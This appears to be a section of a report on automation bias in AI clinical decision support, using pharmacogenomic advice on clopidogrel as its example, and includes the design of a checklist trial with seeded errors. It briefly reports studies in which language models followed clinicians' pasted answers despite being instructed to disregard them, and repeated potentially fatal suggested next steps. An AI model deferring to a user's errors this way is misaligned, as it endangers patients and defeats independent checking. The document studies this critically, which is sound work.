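An experiment with students did include a group that skipped the review step. It was not a clinical study. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 tasks, such as logic problems and questions about graphs. The students answered each one, and two-thirds of them then consulted ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.4, before giving a final answer. Half of the students who used ChatGPT also had to answer three questions before they finalised their answers:

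- "What is my own reason for the answer before relying on AI?"
- "Which part of the AI explanation is supported by evidence rather than fluency?"
- "What would make me reject the ChatGPT recommendation?"

Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations without these questions and 39.7% with them. ChatGPT was correct about two-thirds of the time in both groups, so the quality of its advice does not explain the difference. The questions added about 18 seconds to each task, an increase of roughly a fifth, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time alone.

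The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Students were right in 72.4% of tasks with ChatGPT alone and 75.1% with the added questions. Based on the reported spread of scores, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −0.7 to 6.1 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Since a third of the advice was wrong, the questions stopped students from accepting about 7.5 wrong recommendations per 100 tasks, but students gained fewer than three right answers per 100 tasks. Each task had four options, so some students probably rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer and then chose another wrong one. Others may have rejected good advice.

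Ren reports that both groups usually followed correct advice, but the published figures are too inconsistent to show how much correct advice the questions led students to reject. According to the paper, students using ChatGPT alone gave the same final answer as ChatGPT in 59% of tasks. If they also accepted 62.4% of the wrong advice, their accuracy could not have exceeded about 51%, but the paper reports 72.4%.

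These three questions would fit any task, yet they reduced acceptance of wrong advice, whereas the general prompt in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment did little. One possible reason is that the undergraduates had a specific recommendation to question, while the medical students only had to think of more diagnoses. The undergraduates also had everything they needed on the screen, whereas a doctor asked what would justify rejecting clopidogrel could correctly write "a non-working copy of CYP2C19" without opening the laboratory report that shows one.

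## Asking for the clinician's answer first, or showing how uncertain the advice is

A checklist gives the clinician more work after the advice appears. A hospital can instead hold the advice back until the clinician has recorded a decision, or show how likely the advice is to be wrong. It should judge all three methods by how often clinicians resist wrong advice, how often they adopt correct advice, and how long they take to decide.

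None of the experiments below used genomic advice. Two were about prescribing in intensive care, one was about pharmacists checking dispensed medicines, and the rest were about diagnosis. The advice came from AI in all but one simulation, where it came from researchers who presented it as AI-generated.

### What a recorded first answer can do

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. A doctor who first reads "clopidogrel 75 mg once daily" may look through the chart for reasons to agree and then stop. If the doctor has to decide before seeing the software's recommendation, they read the chart without its influence, and any disagreement with the software is then obvious.

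But doctors can also anchor on their own answer, which can lead them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept 487 of 569 right answers (85.6%) when the AI's advice was wrong. They adopted its correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10.0%) where they had first been wrong.

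At those rates, good software would barely improve accuracy. In the earlier example, where clinicians are right in 60% of cases unaided and the software is right in 90%, the formula gives a final accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 82.2% for the less stubborn clinicians.

The study can't show that answering first made the dermatologists stick to their answers, because it did not compare them with a group that saw the advice first. They also trusted the AI less than the general public did in a similar experiment. The physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they adopted 64% of its correct advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) cites better evidence from a 2022 study, in which veterinary radiologists who saw the advice after making a first decision agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong.

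### Seventy doctors, with the AI first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared asking for doctors' answers before and after showing them the AI's. It gave 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, they answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnoses, supporting evidence and next steps.

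Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so it could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Doctors who used only conventional resources scored 75% overall.

This result favours showing the advice first, but the advice was unusually helpful. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so anything that led doctors to rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. The researchers used the model's real output and did not plant errors, so the trial can't show which order better helps doctors keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Helping them do so is the main reason for asking them to answer first.

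Having doctors answer first did reveal some harm that the averages hide. Among the 146 cases in that group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12. A hospital can't count the cases in which its software made a decision worse unless it records the doctor's first answer.

The extra time was modest for a diagnostic case. Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI's answer came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six doctors in the answer-first group did not always follow the instructions. Without them, the group's average was 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was statistically significant. Even a much smaller delay would be noticeable on an ordering screen, since clinicians at the cancer centre described earlier spent a median of seven seconds on a genomic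 alert.

### Order and deference among primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also randomised whether physicians answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. The 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 skin conditions from photographs, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Every physician made two decisions per photograph, so that neither group had more chances to reconsider. Those who answered first saw the AI's advice before their second decision, and those who saw the advice first made their second decision with it hidden.

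The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by about two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.1 to 5.0.

The order did seem to change how physicians used the advice. Xu and colleagues called physicians "deferential" if they answered correctly only in cases where the AI was right. Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 percentage points, when the advice came with an explanation written by a language model. Xu describes this deference as a form of automation bias in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the version of the study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026.

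The measure is hard to interpret because the task was so difficult. Without help, physicians gave the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would have about a 78% chance of getting both of the cases in which the AI was wrong wrong too, and would then look deferential. Wrong advice barely lowered physicians' accuracy, but this is weak evidence of resilience because their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

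Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a broader conclusion than the two trials support. Neither found that answering first improves overall accuracy, though Xu's trial offers some evidence that it reduces deference to the AI, at least when the advice comes with fluent reasons.

### Doctors who set a dose first

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice after giving their own answer. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. In two of the six cases, those doses were dangerously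 high or low.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure was 92% when it included cases where they asked for a senior opinion. The nurse then followed a script to argue for some of the unsafe doses, but rarely changed anyone's mind.

They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If they behaved the same way with software that was right 98% of the time, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones per 1,000. Stopping a safe dose does not necessarily harm the patient, because the doctor may choose another safe dose, but hospital staff would need time for the interventions.

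No group saw the AI's dose first, so the experiment can't show how much of this caution came from answering beforehand. The unsafe doses were also extreme. A recommendation of standard-dose clopidogrel for an intermediate metaboliser looks ordinary, so doctors would probably stop it less often.

### Keeping the first answer away from the model

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system before it advised them. The model sometimes followed those answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The two groups therefore differed in more than order, because the AI's opinion was not independent when the doctor went first. This may partly explain why the AI-first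 group made better final decisions.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 61 published cases. Some models were run at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in all. When the researchers added reasoning from an invented clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The decline was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 versions. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

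GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggested next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Newer models or higher reasoning settings may reduce the problem, but a hospital can prevent the model from copying a doctor's errors by generating the advice before the model receives the doctor's answer.

Withholding the clinician's answer from the model can make the model less accurate. Seeing an expert clinician's reasoning raised the rate at which models included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 points. But the expert's list contained the right diagnosis, so some of this gain came from repeating the expert, which doesn't check the expert's answer. If a doctor writes "normal metaboliser" and the model repeats it, a prompt triggered by disagreement never appears.

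### What explanations add

Many designers add the AI's reasons to try to make its advice easier to judge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that the format matters. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| Output | Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
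|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but this is doubtful because radiologists in their study followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Part of the benefit came from the model, which was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases that the AI got right in every format or wrong in every format.

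When the ranked list's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it far more often than they followed wrong diagnoses in the other two formats, even though the list also showed alternatives. This is a reason for caution about using ranked lists in genomic reports. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may seem complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. A screen that offers ticagrelor, prasugrel and standard-dose clopidogrel could likewise discourage a clinician from considering other options for a patient who needs something else.

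Physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment gained more from a prediction alone (25.8 points) than from one with a language model's explanation (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. For members of the public judging whether moles were cancerous, however, adding explanations helped more than a prediction alone when the AI was right and hurt more when it was wrong (a loss of 21.1 points, against 14.6).

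Explanations also added little in prescribing. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. An AI's suggested dose shifted the fluid prescription by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with 85 ml per hour when the doctors also saw a list of the patient data that had most influenced the AI. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the advice no more closely than the others, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between explanations.

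Eye-tracking in Festor and colleagues' simulation suggests one reason. The 19 doctors with usable recordings glanced at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

### Showing uncertainty to pharmacists

An uncertainty display tells clinicians how confident the software is in each recommendation, so they can check the doubtful ones more carefully. Lester's trial tested this with 30 US pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. Half had an opaque AI, which showed only whether the tablet's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The others also saw a histogram of the probabilities the AI gave to different medicines.

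The AI was normally 98.5% accurate, but Lester chose images so that 21% of its advice was wrong. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. The figures without AI come from a different set of images, so comparisons with that column are less reliable.

| Bottle and advice | No AI | Opaque AI | AI showing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine, AI advised rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
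| Wrong medicine, AI advised accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right medicine, AI advised accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine, AI advised rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester concludes that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists from following advice to accept the wrong medicine. The evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so each percentage is based on 30 decisions, and the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two decisions (25 right versus 23).

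A more reliable pattern is that pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected more of the bottles the AI advised accepting, including correct ones, which accounts for the unnecessary double-checks. Per 100 bottles in the trial, pharmacists with the uncertainty display missed about 1.2 wrong medicines and rejected about 5.7 right ones. Those with the opaque AI missed about 2.3 and rejected about 3.5. Pharmacists with the opaque AI therefore made more correct decisions overall, but the uncertainty display did less harm if missing a wrong medicine is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary double-check.

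That trade-off would look worse in a pharmacy where errors are rare. Suppose 2% of bottles contain the wrong medicine, the AI is always right, and pharmacists respond as they did in the trial. Per 1,000 bottles, pharmacists using the uncertainty display would catch about one more wrong medicine than those using the opaque AI, and would do about 50 more unnecessary double-checks. Pharmacists might become less cautious if the histogram nearly always showed high confidence, but the trial lasted about an hour, too short to show whether they would.

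Pharmacists responded faster with the display than with the opaque AI, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were also faster with the display than without AI, except when the AI advised rejecting a correct bottle, which slowed them down. They were never faster with the opaque AI than without AI. When the AI correctly advised rejecting a bottle, they took an average of 5.4 seconds with the display and 6.3 with the opaque AI. They were slowest when it advised rejecting a correct bottle, taking 7.6 seconds with the display and 9.3 with the opaque AI.

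*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists confidence signals among the features of systems that clinicians trusted to an appropriate degree. But 3 of the 11 studies of these systems also found over-reliance or similar biases, so confidence signals do not guarantee good judgement.

### A traffic light from three models

A hospital can also use other models to evaluate the advice and show the clinician a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in the trial mentioned earlier, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

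The trial showed physicians in the treatment group how accurately ChatGPT had performed on standard medical tests, to set their general expectations of it. They also saw a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three models. The trial's registration lists these as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that gave the advice also helped rate it. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

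The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any safeguard against wrong AI advice, though the true benefit could be very small. By comparison, flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points in Qazi's earlier trial.

Because the treatment group received both components, the trial can't show which one worked. The accuracy figure alone might have made physicians more careful, in which case a hospital could skip the three extra models. To find out, researchers would need four groups: one with only the accuracy figure, one with only the extra models, one with both and one with neither.

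The published result also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores in those cases rose by about 15 points. But green or orange lights may have encouraged physicians to accept good advice, which would raise the average without reducing automation bias.

The green light can mislead when the models make the same mistake. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of wrong recommendations. All three would miss only 0.8% of them if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they always failed on the same cases, which is no better than using one model. Whenever all three missed an error, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong recommendation, which could be more persuasive than no light.

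Models trained on similar texts could well share errors, and models given the same faulty input almost certainly will. If someone enters the genotype \*1/\*1 for a patient who has \*2/\*17, three excellent models can all approve standard-dose clopidogrel. The trial's errors may also have been easier to detect than real ones, because the researchers inserted them deliberately. GPT-5.1 might be less likely to detect its own mistakes.

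### What each method would need in pharmacogenomics

Having clinicians answer first works best when they are often right. Many prescribers can't answer a genomic question confidently, and those Herr and colleagues interviewed were largely unfamiliar with CPIC's guidelines. An ordinary alert already appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, but the doctor may not have considered the patient's genes when choosing it.

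Suppose prescribers are right about such questions only 20% of the time unaided and the software is right 98% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, prescribers would be right and the advice wrong in only about four, while prescribers would be wrong and the advice right in 784. If answering first raised resistance to wrong advice from 50% to 100%, it would prevent two errors. If it also lowered the adoption of correct advice from 70% to 65%, it would cause 39 errors.

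Asking for the clinician's answer first is more likely to help when the clinician is a pharmacist who regularly translates genotypes and would often be right unaided. Prescribers could first answer a narrower question, such as which genotype the laboratory reported or whether the patient takes a drug that blocks CYP2D6. They can answer these from the record without knowing the guideline.

| Method | What it would need | Errors it could miss |
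|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | A reviewer who is often right unaided, and advice generated without that answer | Mistakes that the reviewer and the software share |
| Uncertainty display | Confidence figures that match the software's real error rate | Mistakes made with high confidence, such as a correct reading of another patient's report |
| Warning signal | Checks that use different data or methods from the original advice | Mistakes that all the checks share |
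| Structured review template | A laboratory report and translation table that are easy to open | Facts that the reviewer copies without understanding |

Uncertainty is hard to display for fixed rules, because a rule either matches or doesn't. A hospital could still show gaps in the data the rule uses, for example that the test did not look for rare versions of CYP2C19 or that the medication list is out of date. For a language model, the hospital would have to check that recommendations marked 90% certain are right about 90% of the time.

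A fixed rule might be better than another language model for triggering warnings. A program that takes the genotype directly from the laboratory's system and looks it up in CPIC's table would not repeat a model's misreading. It would easily catch the \*2/\*17 error, but it could not detect a swapped sample or determine whether a frail patient should take the recommended drug.

Inexperienced prescribers pose the hardest problem for all these methods. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu observes that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most easily misled by it. The physicians in his team's study who tended to defer to the AI had been less accurate before they saw any advice.

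One possible compromise is to show the evidence before the recommendation. Lester cites an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation and then made their own decision. Their decisions improved, and this was the only one of the three arrangements tested in which they also learned from the task. A genomic version could show the reported genotype, the matching row of the translation table and the patient's other drugs, then reveal the recommendation only after the doctor had chosen. Doctors would have something to base a first answer on, but they would need to trust that the software had found the right report.

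## Designing, testing and monitoring a checklist for pharmacogenomic advice

A review form could catch errors that a tick box would miss, as two hypothetical patients illustrate. Both have had a heart attack, have a new coronary stent and take clopidogrel with aspirin. The laboratory reports that both have the CYP2C19 genotype \*2/\*2, which makes them poor metabolisers, and an AI system then gives wrong advice for each.

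### A misread genotype and an overlooked stroke

The first patient is a 58-year-old man who weighs 82 kg. He started on ticagrelor, but it made him breathless, so his doctor switched him to clopidogrel and ordered the genetic test. The AI misreads the result and advises, "Normal CYP2C19 metabolism. Continue clopidogrel 75 mg once daily."

His treatment up to that point is ordinary. The *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS*, the US guideline for heart attacks and unstable angina, recommends prasugrel or ticagrelor for most patients who receive a stent. It recommends clopidogrel when those drugs are unavailable, unsafe for the patient or hard to tolerate, and notes that ticagrelor causes breathlessness in about 10% to 15% of patients. *Beyond trial and error* (Tan, 2026) describes a real patient in Singapore who became breathless on ticagrelor after a heart attack. His genetic test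 showed that clopidogrel would suit him.

The invented man's test shows the opposite. CPIC, the Dutch and French groups and the UK guideline by Dello Russo and colleagues all recommend a different drug for a poor metaboliser with a stent. The US label, FDA's *PLAVIX (clopidogrel bisulfate) tablets, for oral use*, has a boxed warning that advises doctors to consider a different drug. Prasugrel would be a reasonable choice for him. The mistake could also last a long time, because patients normally take two antiplatelet drugs for at least 12 months after a heart attack, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025).

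The second patient is a 66-year-old woman. The AI reads her genotype correctly and recommends replacing clopidogrel with prasugrel, but a letter from another hospital describes a stroke she had four years ago. The US guideline classes prasugrel after a stroke as harmful, and the drug's label, Eli Lilly's *EFFIENT- prasugrel hydrochloride tablet, film coated*, contraindicates it. The label reports that, in the trial comparing the two drugs, 6.5% of patients with an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack who took prasugrel had a stroke, compared with 1.2% of those who took clopidogrel. Among other patients, the rate was about 1% on either drug.

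Ticagrelor may suit her, but the doctor has to find out what kind of stroke she had, because the FDA label rules the drug out for anyone who has ever had bleeding inside the skull. If her stroke was a bleed, neither alternative is safe and a cardiologist has to decide what to do.

### What a tick and a form would catch

A box marked "I have reviewed this recommendation" would probably not help a doctor catch either error. Both pieces of advice are consistent and plausible, so the doctor could read every word, tick the box honestly and still prescribe the wrong drug.

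A short form could instead ask for five things. The table shows what each item would do for the two patients.

| Item | Man with the misread genotype | Woman with the past stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype, copied from the laboratory report | Catches the error | Agrees with the AI |
| Guideline and its date | Catches it only if the doctor looks up \*2/\*2 | Catches it only if the doctor reads the exceptions |
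| Interacting drugs | Does not help | Does not help |
| Contraindications to the alternative | Does not help, because the AI proposes no alternative | Catches the error if the doctor finds the letter |
| Decision and reason | Does not help by itself | Does not help by itself |

The form should hide the AI's reading until the doctor enters the genotype. Since the doctor may not know what \*2/\*2 means, the form should then look up the phenotype and show "poor metaboliser" next to the AI's "normal".

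The guideline item is a weak check because the AI could cite the right guideline and the right year in both cases. PharmGKB's *Annotation of CPIC Guideline for clopidogrel and CYP2C19* summarises CPIC's advice as to use prasugrel or ticagrelor "if no contraindication". A hurried doctor could find the words "poor metabolizer" and "prasugrel" there and miss the condition that matters for the woman.

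A date also means little unless the doctor knows which version is current. CPIC's clopidogrel guideline dates from 2022 and the Dutch one from 2018, and Dello Russo and colleagues still used both in their 2026 review of cardiology guidelines. But the American College of Cardiology's *New in Clinical Guidance* (2026) listed new guidance on antiplatelet drugs in September, which a hospital would need to check before setting the reference answers for these cases. A pharmacist should maintain the list of current versions, and the form should fill in the date automatically.

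The item on interacting drugs helps neither patient, but it would help other patients. According to the UK guideline, omeprazole, a common stomach medicine, and the antidepressant fluoxetine can block CYP2C19 and cause the phenoconversion described earlier.

The contraindications item should ask about the drug the doctor finally chooses. In the man's case the AI proposes no alternative, so a doctor who spots the misread genotype and switches him to prasugrel might otherwise leave the item blank. The item should also ask specific questions. For prasugrel, it should ask whether the patient has ever had a stroke or transient ischaemic attack, is bleeding now, is 75 or older, or weighs less than 60 kg. The label generally advises against prasugrel from the age of 75 and suggests considering half the usual daily dose for patients under 60 kg.

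The last item, the decision and its reason, comes too late to catch many errors. It is still worth including because the next doctor needs to know why the patient takes prasugrel.

### When the form should appear

Many genomic alerts appear only when the software recommends a change. A form with the same trigger would never appear for the man, because the AI advised his doctor to continue the current drug. A form that appeared only for patients the AI had labelled poor metabolisers would miss him too. The trigger should therefore depend on facts the hospital can establish separately from the AI's conclusion, such as an order for clopidogrel and the existence of a CYP2C19 result.

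But a form for every such patient would mostly interrupt good prescribing, and doctors would soon learn that it rarely matters. By the UK guideline's figures, about 71% of people of European ancestry are normal, rapid or ultrarapid metabolisers, who have no genetic reason to avoid the standard dose.

A better plan is to let a simple program compare the AI's reading with the laboratory's genotype first. For drugs where a mistake could cause serious harm, the form would then appear in three situations:

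- The program and the AI disagree about the patient's metabolism.
- The record holds no coded genotype to compare, for example because the result is in a PDF.
- The AI recommends a drug the patient does not already take.

The man's form would appear because of the disagreement, and the woman's because prasugrel is new to her. The hospital should also require the form for a random sample of the remaining recommendations, perhaps one in 20, to find out what these rules miss.

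### Who fills it in, and how much work each answer takes

The hospital could split the form, with a pharmacist checking the genotype and guideline and the prescriber checking the patient's history. In *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach to Evaluate the Design of Current Pharmacogenomics*, the usability study at UF Health, seven of the ten physicians reported seeing a genomic alert less than once a month, and one would not have known what the genotype \*3/\*4 meant.

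If the form is split between a pharmacist and a prescriber, each may assume that the other has checked the whole recommendation. The form should name who is responsible for each item, and the prescriber should see the pharmacist's entries before making the final decision. If no pharmacist is on duty, the prescriber needs a number to call and permission to start a safe temporary treatment, because the patient can't go without an antiplatelet drug while the form awaits review.

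The hospital also has to decide what happens after discharge. Dello Russo and colleagues recommend that the specialist team that ordered the test also choose the treatment and send both the result and the decision to the patient's general practitioner (GP). Otherwise, a GP who sees only "clopidogrel" on an old medication list might restart it.

A checklist should ask for the same items whatever the doctor decides, so that accepting and rejecting the advice take the same amount of work. Some physicians in the UF Health study wanted the alert to hide its acknowledgment section unless they continued with the drug that had triggered it. That would be convenient, but it would add work only for doctors who disagreed with the alert. For the man whom the AI advises to keep taking clopidogrel, the same design would add work only for doctors who agreed with the advice.

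The design still favours the AI's advice if accepting clopidogrel takes one click but prescribing prasugrel means closing the screen, searching for the drug and entering a dose. One physician in the UF Health study found it cumbersome to leave the alert and asked for links to the orders. The form could link to orders for all the usual antiplatelet drugs and to a blank order, with none selected in advance.

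### What software should check

People should not have to copy facts that software can compare reliably. The automatic genotype lookup would have caught the man's error without a form. A program can also match the name and date of birth on the laboratory report with the patient's record, and check age, weight, kidney tests and coded diagnoses. It would catch the woman's error only if someone had entered the stroke as a coded diagnosis, because a letter is much harder for a fixed rule to use.

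The prototype in *PillHarmonics* shows that much of this is possible. When a doctor orders a drug, the prototype gathers the patient's genotype, other medicines, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, then combines the warnings in one message. The 13 clinicians and pharmacists who reviewed it using invented patients liked having everything on one screen but did not expect it to save time.

The prototype also checked the drug the doctor had ordered more thoroughly than the alternative it suggested, a gap that a hospital should test for. For the man described earlier, who was taking rifampicin, it suggested ticagrelor despite the interaction between the two drugs. Its developers plan to check alternatives for interactions in a later version.

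Reference tables can contain mistakes too. The UK guideline was published on 3 December 2025 with a wrong record code for rapid metabolisers, which was corrected on 26 December. A hospital that copied the table between those dates would have had to find and replace the code. Each table needs someone responsible for it, who tests it with known genotypes and records every change.

This leaves the clinician with the work that software does badly, such as finding an uncoded stroke in a letter and asking the patient about it. The form can drop the genotype item if the software has read the result directly from the laboratory's system, but should keep it if the result exists only as a PDF.

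### A trial with seeded errors

A hospital should test the form before relying on it. The most informative test is a simulation that randomly assigns clinicians to three groups, all of which see the same AI advice. One group has no extra step, another ticks a box, and the third completes the form. Comparing the second and third groups shows whether asking clinicians for facts is more effective than asking them only to tick a box.

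Randomly assigning each clinician to one version is safer than giving everyone all three, because a doctor who has just used the form may keep opening the laboratory report in later cases. That would make the tick look more effective than it is.

Each clinician could review 12 invented patients, with correct advice for nine and a seeded error for three. The errors should test different items on the form:

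- The AI calls a poor metaboliser normal and recommends continuing clopidogrel.
- The AI recommends prasugrel for a poor metaboliser with a past stroke.
- The AI recommends ticagrelor for a poor metaboliser who takes rifampicin.

Every case in which the advice is wrong needs a matching version in which the same advice is right. For example, prasugrel would be correct for a similar patient who has never had a stroke. Some clinicians would see one version and the rest would see the other. Clinicians who simply distrusted prasugrel would then do well only on the version where it was wrong, while those who checked the patient's history would do well on either.

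The cases also need answers that experts accept. Poor metabolisers make better test patients, because guidelines disagree about whether some intermediate metabolisers can take a double dose of clopidogrel. The patients should have had heart attacks rather than planned stent procedures. Dello Russo and colleagues note that US and UK regulators have not approved prasugrel or ticagrelor for planned procedures, so experts might disagree about the answer. Before anyone takes part, two or three specialists should list the acceptable prescriptions and grade the harm of the others.

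The simulated record should make checking about as hard as it is in the clinic. The laboratory report should have its own page, and the stroke should appear in one of several letters. The trial software should log which pages each participant opens. Every participant should complete a practice case first, since prescribers in *Optimizing pharmacogenomic clinical decision support* found the genetic results faster on their second attempt. The instructions should describe the AI in the same neutral words to all three groups.

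The test would also benefit from including a patient whose advice contains an error that no checklist item mentions, and from analysing that case separately. If clinicians with the checklist miss the error more often than those without it, the checklist may be narrowing their attention to its questions.

### How many clinicians the trial needs

The main outcome is the commission error rate, meaning the share of seeded errors that clinicians follow. Assume that clinicians with no extra step follow 50% of them, which is within the range of earlier experiments, and that the form would be worth having if it cut this to 35%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of independent decisions they need in each group is

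n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of finding a real difference. The middle term measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial is designed to detect.

Three decisions by one clinician are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful each time. If the correlation between one clinician's decisions is 0.2, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.4. Each group then needs about 234 decisions, or 78 clinicians with three seeded errors each. The three groups together need 234 clinicians.

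That number depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|
| None | 78 |
| Correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | About 100 |
| Six seeded errors per clinician instead of three | 56 |
| Stricter threshold, to allow for comparing all three pairs of groups | About 104 |
| Fall from 30% to 21% instead of 50% to 35% | About 170 |
| Fall from 50% to 45% | About 729 |

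Planting six errors would reduce the number of clinicians needed, but they might come to expect mistakes and check more than they would at work. A small pilot would help more, because it would show how often local clinicians follow the errors and how much this varies between them.

The last row limits what the trial can establish about the tick. With 78 clinicians per group, the confidence interval for the difference between the tick and no step would extend about 11 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A result near zero would rule out a large benefit, but the tick might still prevent a few errors.

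For comparison, *Trust or Verify*, the registered trial of diagnosis with ChatGPT-4o, planned for 25 doctors in each of two groups. This was expected to be enough to detect an eight-point difference because the main outcome is a detailed score with partial credit for each case. Scoring a prescription only as right or wrong gives less information. Under the assumptions above, a trial with 25 clinicians per group could reliably detect only a fall from 50% to about 25%.

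### Measuring lost benefit and time

The nine patients with correct advice are there to show whether the form makes clinicians reject good recommendations, which could cancel its benefit, as in the earlier checklist example. If 90% of the AI's advice is right, cutting commission errors from 50% to 35% would prevent at most 15 wrong prescriptions per 1,000. A drop in accuracy of about 1.7 percentage points when the advice is right would cancel that gain. If 98% of the advice is right, the gain would be smaller, and a drop of about 0.3 points would cancel it.

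A trial of this size can't measure such small losses. In each group, 78 clinicians would make 702 decisions with correct advice, but because decisions by the same clinician are correlated, these would provide only about as much information as 270 independent decisions. If clinicians were right in 88% of these cases, the confidence interval for the difference between groups would extend about 5.5 points in each direction. Reliably detecting a 1.7-point loss would require more than 1,700 clinicians per group.

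A hospital can avoid much of this problem by using the form only where errors are common. Suppose 30% of the advice is wrong in the cases the automatic checks select. The same fall in commission errors would then prevent up to 45 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 forms, and accuracy with correct advice would have to fall by 6.4 points to cancel that benefit. The trial could rule out a loss that large if it found little or no difference between the groups.

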